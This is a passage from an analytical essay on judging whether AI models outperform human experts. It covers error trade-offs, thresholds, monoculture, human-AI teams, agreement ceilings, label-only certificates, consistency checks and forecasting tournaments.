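| **Expert** | 85 | 15 | 90 |
| **Model** | 95 | 5 | 180 |

The model has higher sensitivity than the expert (95% against 85%) but lower specificity (80% against 90%). A developer could correctly report that the model misses two thirds fewer cases than the expert, and a critic could correctly reply that the model is right on only 815 people while the expert is right on 895.

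Whether the expert or the model is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed case is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, the expert's mistakes add up to 15*m* + 90 and the model's to 5*m* + 180. The model's total is lower only if a missed case is worse than nine false alarms. That is easily true if the disease is fatal but treatable when found early, and a false alarm leads to one more blood test. It may not be true if each false alarm leads to surgery.

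The ratio of nine applies only where one person in ten is ill. If the same expert and model screened 1,000 people of whom 10 were ill, the model would find one more of them on average and raise 99 more false alarms. Missing a case would then have to be worse than raising 99 false alarms for the model to be the better choice.

Even where the model is preferable on cost, it may not be the better judge. The expert could perhaps also have found 95 ill people by calling more of the doubtful scans positive. The fair test is to compare sensitivity at equal specificity. Most models give each scan a score, so an investigator can raise the threshold until the model also raises 90 false alarms, and then count the ill people it finds:

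- If it finds 85, the model and the expert are equally good at this specificity and had only set different thresholds.
- If it finds 91, the model is better at telling ill people from healthy ones.
- If it finds 80, the expert is better, although the model first appeared to be more sensitive.

With only 100 ill people, a lead of six could still be due to chance. If the model found ten that the expert missed and the expert found four that the model missed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.11. The investigator should also choose the new threshold on a separate set of cases, because tuning it to the test cases will make the model look better than it is.

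If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, the investigator can ask experts to rate their suspicion on a scale, then count weaker suspicions as positive until their false alarms match the model's. Comparing AUCs avoids choosing a threshold. But the AUC also counts thresholds nobody would use, so two judges can have the same AUC even though one is clearly better at the thresholds people would use.

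Comparing a model with the average of several experts can make it look better than them when it is only equally skilled. Suppose two experts have the same skill, but the strict one finds 70 of the 100 ill people with 45 false alarms, and the lenient one finds 95 with 180. Their average is 82.5 found with 112.5 false alarms. A model with the same skill and a threshold between theirs might find 85 with 90 false alarms, as might a third expert. The model would seem to beat the average expert on both counts, even though it differs from the two experts only in its threshold.

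Errors that lean in different directions can be hard to interpret, as a recent study of rectal cancer shows. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with radiologists on 46 patients. Both judged from CT scans whether a tumour had grown beyond the muscle layer of the bowel wall, which helps doctors decide whether to treat it before surgery. The correct answers came from examining the tumours after they were removed.

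| | Patients staged correctly | Advanced tumours missed (of 19) | Early tumours called advanced (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists** | 38 | 1 | 7 |
| **AI system** | 37 | 5 | 4 |

Tsai and colleagues suggest that the radiologists erred on the side of caution, while the system's errors, split more evenly between misses and false alarms, show no such bias. But an even split is not better in itself. The system missed four more of the advanced tumours than the radiologists did and raised three fewer false alarms, so it is preferable only if missing an advanced tumour is less than three quarters as bad as raising a false alarm. If missing an advanced tumour is the worse mistake, the radiologists' caution was reasonable.

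The whole pattern could arise because the system and the radiologists used different thresholds for calling a tumour advanced. One could test this by lowering the system's threshold until it also called seven early tumours advanced, but the published comparison covers only one threshold. The numbers are also very small. Even if the radiologists found every advanced tumour that the system found and four more, the p-value would be 0.125.

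### Which mistakes has the model added?

A model that finds more cases than an expert at equal specificity can still do more harm. The totals count all missed cases equally, but a large, fast-growing tumour matters more than a tiny one that may never cause symptoms. If the expert's 15 missed patients mostly have small tumours and 4 of the model's 5 have large ones, the model's misses may lead to more deaths. The hurried pathologists in the lymph node contest, for instance, missed mostly small metastases. The extra cases a model finds should also be checked for severity, because finding more harmless tumours doesn't help patients. A model that fails these checks may still be more accurate, but its accuracy is a poor measure of what patients need.

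A model can also be better than the expert on average but worse for one group. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 scans come from adults and 200 from children, and the expert is right on 90% of each. A model that is right on 94% of the adults' scans and 84% of the children's gets 752 + 168 = 920 right, which is the 92% from the running example. It makes 40% fewer errors than the expert on adults (48 instead of 80) but 60% more on children (32 instead of 20).

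A failure here means the model has moved mistakes from one group to another. The hospital could use it for adults only, or the developers could train it on more scans of children. But results for small groups are uncertain, and an investigator who tests 20 groups should expect about one to look unusual by chance.

Results from a new hospital, or from later patients, show whether the advantage depends on the original setting. The expert has to read the new cases too. If the model falls from 92% to 86% while the expert falls from 90% to 82%, the new cases are harder and the model's lead has grown. If only the model gets worse, there are two main possibilities. A different scanner may have shifted all the model's scores upwards, so that it raises more false alarms but still ranks ill people above healthy ones. A new threshold will fix that. If the model no longer ranks them well, it had learned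 something specific to the first hospital.

Test cases that seem new to the investigator may resemble the model's training data. Researchers long tested image networks on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar flaws. Li and colleagues found many images with such flaws in the web collections now used to train networks, so a high score no longer showed that a network could handle unfamiliar pictures. When they tested networks on stranger distortions of their own design, scores were much lower and varied more between networks.

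A model can also be right because it relies on a clue that won't always hold. In one of those distortions, small image patches cover up to about 92% of the object. The best network was right on 53.4% of these images and the best person on 35.7%. Li and colleagues think the networks used what remained of the background, although they did not test this directly. Water, for example, helps identify a boat, but not when the boat is on a trailer. An investigator can test for such clues by changing the background, or by hiding the object and checking whether the answer stays the same. If the model depends on the clue, its accuracy holds only where the clue is reliable. The researchers who studied knee pain ruled out one clue by showing that their network also predicted pain better within each racial group.

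The last check is what happens when many hospitals use the same model. Suppose every patient gets a second reading at another hospital. If two radiologists are each wrong on 10% of scans and err independently, both are wrong on 1%. If both hospitals use the model, which is wrong on 8%, the second reading repeats the first, so 8% of scans are wrong both times. The less accurate radiologists would leave fewer patients with two wrong answers, unless their errors overlapped so much that κ between them was above about 0.78.

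According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan described this problem in 2021. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a measured example. Ten copies of one language model, forecasting together, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. They were right on 67.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

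Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which every employer or lender turns away the same person. The second-reading example partly supports their doubt, because the effect of sharing an algorithm depends on how much the human decisions already overlap. But a hospital that relies on second readings to catch errors loses that protection if the same model does both readings.

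### When are different mistakes useful?

Different mistakes are useful if someone can tell which judge to believe. On the 1,000 scans, the model and the expert are both right on 850, and exactly one of them is right on another 120. Someone who always believed the right one on those 120 would be right on 970 scans, or 97%, 5 percentage points better than the model alone.

κ is most informative here. If the model and the expert erred independently, they would share 8 errors, and the perfect chooser would reach 99.2% accuracy. If the expert also made all 80 of the model's errors, the chooser could do no better than the model's 92%.

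A less accurate judge can therefore be the more useful partner. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that adding a machine's predictions to one person's can help more than adding a second person's, even if the machine is less accurate than the person. Likewise, a person and a machine together can beat a combination of machines that are each more accurate than the person.

Even a fixed rule can take advantage of different errors, without anyone having to choose between the two judgements. Suppose the expert and the model each find 85 of 100 ill people, with 90 false alarms among 900 healthy ones, and they err independently within each group. If a doctor follows up everyone flagged by either of them, the pair finds about 98 ill people with 171 false alarms. The earlier example found 95 with 180 false alarms by lowering the threshold, so the pair's improvement can't be explained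 by a lower threshold alone. If the expert and the model always flagged the same people, the pair would still find only 85.

In practice, an expert usually sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. The result then depends on how well the expert handles the 120 disagreements:

| What the expert does when they disagree | Accuracy on all 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original answer | 90% |
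| Tosses a coin | 91% |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 92% |
| Picks the right answer three times in four | 94% |
| Always picks the right answer | 97% |

To beat the model alone, the expert has to pick the right answer in more than 70 of the 120 disagreements. If the expert sometimes accepts the model's answer and sometimes rejects it, without knowing when it is likely to be wrong, the team will score between 90% and 92%, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the model alone.

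Studies that compare experts only with and without AI help can't detect this shortfall. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many of these studies the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved just by always following its advice. A harder standard, called complementarity, requires people and AI together to also beat the AI working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to study when a human and an AI together do better than either alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues combined 52 health care studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Teams did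 better when clinicians considered the AI's answer alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

A team of people and AI can be worthwhile without being more accurate than people alone. The same source describes a randomised study in which such teams checked whether cancer patients might be eligible for clinical trials. The teams were as accurate as people who reviewed the records by hand, and they took much less time.

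Hospitals can also investigate further instead of asking the expert to choose. Tsai and colleagues suggest a further review or an MRI scan when the radiologist and the AI system disagree about a tumour. On the 1,000 scans, settling each of the 120 disagreements by biopsy would bring accuracy to 97%, the same as a perfect chooser's, and leave only the 30 shared errors.

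## What can be shown when nobody knows the right answer?

A biopsy can show which of two radiologists misread a scan. For many other judgements, researchers have only the answers that people and models gave, with no test or later event to check them against. They can still measure how often people agree with each other, and many have treated that figure as the highest score a model can reach. The argument is that if two annotators (people who label data) agree in only 80% of cases, nobody can expect a computer to do better.

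### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked in research on language processing for the origin of the claim that a system cannot score higher than its annotators' agreement with each other. They quote six papers that assert it, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that establishes it. They also found 20 systems, described in six other papers, that did score higher than their annotators' agreement. Among these systems, the median score was 0.84 and the median agreement was 0.75.

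Not all 20 are clear counterexamples. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but measure systems with F1, which doesn't. A system's score can then exceed the annotators' agreement only because the measures differ. Boguslav and Cohen point out that kappa and F1 coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark names in a long text, but chance agreement isn't that low in every task they list. In one task, detecting lies in recordings of trials, people did barely better than chance, so their agreement was easy to beat.

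A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the rate at which experts agree is not a ceiling for the model. Suppose two experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. They are both right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators and a model and measured agreement the same way for both. Each case was a single number, and the annotators were more likely to answer yes when it was higher, though their answers were partly random. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new cases, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the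 model and an annotator. The model always gave the more probable answer, so only the annotator's randomness reduced agreement between the model and the annotator.

Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were and how far their thresholds differed. In some versions they also hid information from the model or made its answers random. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, the annotators used information that the model lacked. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

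A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. The simulated cases had no correct answers, only annotators who tended to answer in certain ways. In the earlier example of 300 scans with a misleading shadow, the model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other, but it is less accurate than they are.

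### Certifying a model from labels alone

Xu and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that a model is right more often than the average annotator. They again use only the model's answers and labels from several people, and they combine an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

The cap starts from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and they err independently, both are right on *p*₁*p*₂ of the cases. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible, since some cases are easier than others. The two are then both right on at least *p*₁*p*₂ of the cases, so their agreement is at least *p*₁*p*₂. If all annotators are equally accurate, accuracy squared cannot exceed agreement, which gives

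average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement between them)

Annotators who agree on 81% of cases can therefore be right on at most 90%.

When annotators differ in accuracy, the proof works only if the average includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100% and so raises the cap. If different people agree 81% of the time, the cap with these self-comparisons is 93.5% for three annotators, 92.1% for five and 91.7% for six. Xu and colleagues usually leave them out, which makes little difference with many annotators but can make the cap too low with few. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of cases. Without self-comparisons, the formula caps their average accuracy at 71%, although it is 75%.

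A simpler argument gives almost the same cap without any assumption about how the annotators' errors are related. If two annotators agree on 81% of cases, both could be right on all of those, but at most one can be right on each of the 19% where they disagree. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 81% + 19%/2 = 90.5%.

The floor depends on a pooled human label, usually the annotators' majority vote. The model agrees with this label when both are right or when both make the same mistake. The model is accurate when both are right or when only the model is right. So

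model's accuracy − its agreement with the pooled label = share of cases where only the model is right − share where both make the same mistake

Xu and colleagues assume that when the vote is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the vote's mistake. If so, the model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pooled label. The assumption holds in the first example of 1,000 scans, if the single expert's label stands in for the vote. Of the 100 scans that the expert gets wrong, the model gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so its accuracy of 92% is above its agreement of 88%.

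A model passes if its agreement with the pooled label is higher than the cap. If annotators agree on 81% of cases, the cap is 90%, so a model that matches the pooled label on 92% passes. It passes the strict cap only if there are at least six annotators. Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score that allows for chance variation in both agreement rates. In this example, 10,000 cases would give a confidence of about 93%, but 1,000 would be too few to give any assurance.

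They checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Online workers looked at images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and named the most common colour or shape. The average worker chose the correct colour about 84% of the time and the correct shape about 54% of the time, and both assumptions held. When the workers' vote on the shape was wrong, the weaker of two neural networks was right 58% of the time. But these networks learned to detect objects in computer-generated images, apparently without using the workers' labels, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. Their success is therefore weak evidence about models that train on human labels.

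Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on language tasks:

| Task | Cap on annotators' accuracy | Strict cap | Best model's agreement with the pooled label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| How positive is it, in five grades? | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | Does not pass |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

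Confidence is lower for classifying sentences as positive or negative partly because that test had 1,821 sentences, while the test in the last row had 10,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that some models had already surpassed the average annotator.

### How a worse model can pass

The scans with the misleading shadow are a counterexample. Any two experts agree on all 700 easy scans. On each of the 300 hard ones, the shadow misleads two thirds of the experts, so the chance that two experts are both misled is 4/9 and the chance that both are right is 1/9. They therefore agree on 5/9 of the hard scans, or about 167. Overall, they agree on 86.7% of the scans, which caps their average accuracy at 93.1%.

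With a large group of experts, the pooled label is the answer that most experts give. A model that always gives this answer agrees with the pooled label on every scan and passes by almost 7 percentage points, even though it is right on 70% of the scans and the experts are right on 80%. The confidence score would be about 97%, and more scans of the same kind would bring it closer to 100%.

The cap is valid here because 80% is below 93.1%, but the floor is not. The assumption behind the floor requires the model to be right on at least half of the 300 scans where the experts' vote is wrong, and the model repeats the experts' mistake on all of them.

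Training a model on the same experts' labels makes this failure more likely, because the model learns their shared errors. Xu and colleagues call their assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a model that closely imitates the experts may not satisfy it. The assumption is safer if the vote is wrong only because of which experts happened to label a case, since the model may not repeat such mistakes.

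A few such errors can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the vote is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and the model repeats 70% of those mistakes. Both are then wrong on 7% of all cases, and only the model is right on 3%, so agreement overstates the model's accuracy by 4 points. If the model agrees with the vote on 92% of cases, it is right on 88%, below the annotators' cap of 90%. The model might still be better than the annotators, whose accuracy could be well below the cap, but the certificate no longer proves it.

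Xu and colleagues recommend checking their assumptions against a small set of correct answers, and they mention that collusion among annotators could make the assumptions fail. Annotators with the same training can make the same mistakes without colluding. Checking the floor also takes more correct answers than it may seem, because only the cases the vote gets wrong are informative. If the vote is wrong on 5% of scans, biopsies for 200 scans would reveal only about ten errors.

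No other calculation from the same labels can remove this problem. Suppose the majority had been right on the 300 hard scans. The labels and the rates of agreement would all be the same, but the experts would be right on 90% of the scans and the model on all of them, so the certificate would be correct.

### Can error rates be estimated without correct answers?

Statisticians use latent class models, such as Dawid and Skene's method for finding reliable labellers, to estimate accuracy from labels alone. These models treat the correct answer as a hidden category and estimate the error rates that best fit the pattern of labels. The estimates always depend on assumptions about how the labellers' errors are related.

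Suppose two judges each say whether each patient is ill. Their answers fall into four combinations, and since the four shares must add up to 100%, the data give only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that a second group of patients can supply the missing information. If the illness is more common in one group than in the other, and each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, the two groups give six numbers for six unknowns. With three judges, one group is enough, because it gives seven numbers for seven unknowns.

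Both approaches assume that the judges err independently among ill patients and among healthy ones. Since the data supply only as many numbers as there are unknowns, researchers have nothing left over to test that assumption. Suppose a radiologist and a model read scans from two hospitals, each with 900 patients:

| | Both say ill | Only the radiologist says ill | Only the model says ill | Neither says ill |
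|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 369 | 81 | 81 | 369 |
| **Hospital B** | 81 | 81 | 81 | 657 |

Hui and Walter's method gives 450 ill patients in hospital A and 90 in hospital B, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for each judge. In hospital A, the two judges would both flag the same 0.9 × 0.9 × 450 = 364.5 ill patients and 0.1 × 0.1 × 450 = 4.5 healthy ones on average, for a total of 369 patients.

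Now suppose that 500 patients in hospital A and 100 in hospital B are ill, but a tenth of them have tumours that don't show up on a scan. Both judges read those patients' scans as they would read a healthy person's. The table would be exactly the same, but each judge's sensitivity would be 82% instead of 90%, and the share of ill patients whom both judges miss would be 9% instead of 1%. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

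Statisticians can build shared errors into a latent class model, but that adds unknowns. More judges supply more data but don't reveal an error they all make. In the shadow example, someone with many experts' labels could tell that the 300 hard scans form a separate group. A latent class model that included this group would fit the labels perfectly whether the majority or the minority was right about those scans.

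These methods are more convincing when the judges rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a blood test, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes. A radiologist and a model trained on that radiologist's labels are a poor choice of judges because the model may have learned the radiologist's mistakes.

### What can contradictions prove?

We can detect some mistakes without knowing any correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the model's answers are related in that way too. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction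 doesn't show which.

Contradictions also set a minimum for a model's error rate. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans twice, with an irrelevant change to each file in between, and reverses its answer on 100 of them. One answer in each of those 100 pairs must be wrong, so at least 100 of its 2,000 answers, or 5%, are errors.

Fluri and colleagues tested chess programs, which play far better than people, but people often cannot check whether a program's evaluation of a single position is right. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's rating by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after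 that move it put Black's chance at zero.

Such failures were rare, and letting the program search eight times as much reduced them only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program can therefore be much better than any person and still make mistakes that a beginner could recognise. The checks don't show that a person would have judged those positions better.

Language models contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 11% of the questions. Telling the model to consider both versions of the question together reduced this to 3%, but did not make it more consistent in general. Large differences between its answers to reworded versions of a question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

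Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the check on opposite events, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. The model that repeats the experts' majority answer could read each of the 300 hard scans a thousand times and give the same wrong answer every time.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured each contradiction by how much money a bettor could make from it without risk. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a bettor can pay 40 cents per candidate for a bet that returns a dollar if that candidate loses. At least one candidate must lose, so the bettor spends 80 cents and gets back at least a dollar.

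They compared these scores with accuracy on events from 2024 whose outcomes were known. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Scores on one check correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. This check tests whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event if the first happens, equals the chance of both. But it was the best of ten checks, and another had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, so the strongest results may partly reflect luck. Some of the correlation also arises because stronger models do better at many tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

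Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. So if developers trained a model to pass consistency checks, passing them would be weaker evidence that its forecasts were right.

Stability is a similar clue. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much a model's answers changed. Stable answers were more often correct, but how much more often depended on the task. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUC) was 0.92 for arithmetic word problems but 0.60 for high-school statistics, only slightly better than a coin toss.

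*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes a consistency test in which a model that classifies golden retrievers as dogs, and all dogs as mammals, must also classify golden retrievers as mammals. A model could pass with false answers if it classified golden retrievers as cats, cats as reptiles, and golden retrievers as reptiles. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy and freedom from contradiction as separate measures.

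### What if there is no fact to get right?

A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, even if nobody can find out, but it is less clear that an essay has a correct grade or a crime a correct sentence. Xu and colleagues say that no source of correct answers exists for the language tasks on which they certify models. Anyone who claims that a model makes such judgements better than people has to explain what would make one judgement better than another.

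One possible standard is a person's own usual judgement. Suppose a teacher grades the same essay out of 20 on many days. Her grades average 14 but typically differ from that by 2 points. A model trained on her grading that always gives the essay 14.5 is closer to her usual view than she is on a typical day. This is Goldberg's argument about noise, applied where there is no correct answer to compare with. Researchers can test it by having her grade essays again without seeing her earlier marks. The result would not show that her standards are good, and a colleague might think the essay deserves 11.

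Test designers often define an essay's true score more broadly, as the average grade that a large group of qualified teachers would give it. By this definition, an opinion that nearly all teachers share cannot be an error. Xu and colleagues' certificate works much better under this standard. If the experts' majority answer were correct by definition, the model that copies it would be right on all 1,000 scans and the typical expert on 90% of them. But "superhuman" would then mean only that the model predicts the group's opinion better than a typical member does.

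Averaging judgements makes more sense for some disagreements than for others. One judge may sentence a burglar to six years as a deterrent, and another to two years because she thinks rehabilitation matters more. Four years might serve neither purpose well. The judges disagree about what sentences are for, and treating that disagreement as noise would hide a question that someone has to decide.

A different approach is to ask what people would conclude under better conditions, with all the relevant facts, enough time and no personal interest in the result. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a similar account of ethics, in which moral judgements depend on how an ideal observer would react. If people usually moved towards a model's verdicts after careful reflection, that would be some evidence for those verdicts. But persuasive arguments can also mislead people, and some disagreements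 might remain however long people reflected.

Researchers can also judge decisions by their measurable consequences, such as whether offenders commit further crimes, but these rarely cover everything that matters. A very long sentence for a minor theft might prevent crime and still be unjust.

People who disagree about the right decision can often agree that certain combinations of decisions are wrong. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record. This is a mistake even if nobody knows which suspects should get bail. Passing this test proves little, though, since a system that refused bail to everyone would pass.

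People disagree about whether there are moral facts at all. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a model could judge those claims more accurately than people do, but human verdicts alone could not show it, for the same reason that the experts' labels could not settle the 300 scans. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or culture, so a model could be better only at applying standards that someone has chosen.

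In many past societies, most people accepted slavery. A model that had learned to give their majority verdict would have passed Xu and colleagues' test. A realist can say the model had learned a shared error, but someone who defines the right answer as the majority's would have to say it judged better than the people who objected to slavery.

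## Have models been shown to judge better than experts?

Unlike a moral verdict, a forecast can be checked once the event has happened. If two forecasters disagree about who will win an election, the result shows which of them gave the winner a higher probability, whatever other experts think. Forecasting tournaments therefore have a very strong reference standard, and since 2024 they have compared AI systems with some of the best human forecasters.

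### Forecasting tournaments

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. No contest against selected experts had clearly shown them to be better.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI systems, or bots, and ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Both sides give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and compares it with the combined forecast of ten bots. It picks the bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the questions used for the comparison can't affect which bots are chosen.

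On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the Pros gave to it)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an event happens after the Pros gave it an 80% chance. If the bots gave it 79%, they score −1.3, and if they gave it 65%, they score −21. A positive score means the bots did better. The first four results below come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

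| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. Their lead nearly vanished in 2026, and in both seasons that year it was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't prove the bots have caught up, because the interval for summer 2026, estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, is consistent with the bots being somewhat worse than the Pros or already somewhat better.

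In spring, the Pros also did better than their average lead suggests. They outscored the bots on about 63 of the 99 questions (64%), which would be very unlikely if each team had been equally likely to win each question (p ≈ 0.007). The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual Pros also forecast better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining forecasts helped the bots. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the score worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

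The Metaculus Cup is a larger contest, with hundreds of entrants instead of a chosen panel. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. A year earlier, Metaculus's own entry, a language model with access to news, had come 37th of 551. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

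The win is weaker evidence than it seems. First place among hundreds usually takes luck as well as skill, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for longer, which favours a system that can check the news every hour over people who have other work. The contest with the Pros avoids this by scoring each forecast at a single moment, and four Pros finished ahead of every bot in that contest the same summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results".

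Betting profits are even harder to interpret, because people who lose money rarely make the news. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, according to the Hindustan Times article.

### Are AI systems level with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In a 2015 study, they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Several AI systems now match them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. Half of its questions concern regularly updated data such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

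A system from Cassi AI came closest to the superforecasters overall, and on the market questions it ranked above their median forecast. The institute calls a system level with superforecasters if it can't statistically rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system but about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.15 is too high to show a difference in accuracy, but it is poor evidence that those systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

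The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

The superforecasters in 2024, like the hurried pathologists in the lymph node contest, were not at their best. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but this objection doesn't depend on trusting the company.

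A more serious problem is that AI systems are given the market price on some questions. A system can match the market by copying this price, without any judgement of its own. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, found none that had demonstrably beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market questions may therefore show that both can use a good price, but not which would forecast better without one.

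Several earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests, which ask a model about events that have already happened. If its training data or search results reveal the outcome, the model isn't forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test, by Phan and colleagues, on 177 past questions. They measured the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The human crowd scored 0.0952 and the model 0.0999. The researchers then used a formula to correct the model's probabilities for being consistently too high or too low, which lowered its score to 0.0934. They did not correct the crowd's forecasts, so the model's apparent win may owe more to the correction than to better judgement. Another researcher failed to reproduce the result on different questions.

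Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the next election, remain harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that specialists still thought the systems worse than top superforecasters. Good AI forecasters are also too new for anyone to have tested them over several years.

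These contests test whether AI can judge as well as experts, but not whether a model trained to imitate people's judgement can exceed it. Most of the systems are general language models with search tools and instructions for researching a question. Some developers also train them on the outcomes of past questions. The models may have learned a great deal from human writing, but nobody trained them mainly to reproduce the forecasts of the people they compete with.

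### A randomised trial of breast screening

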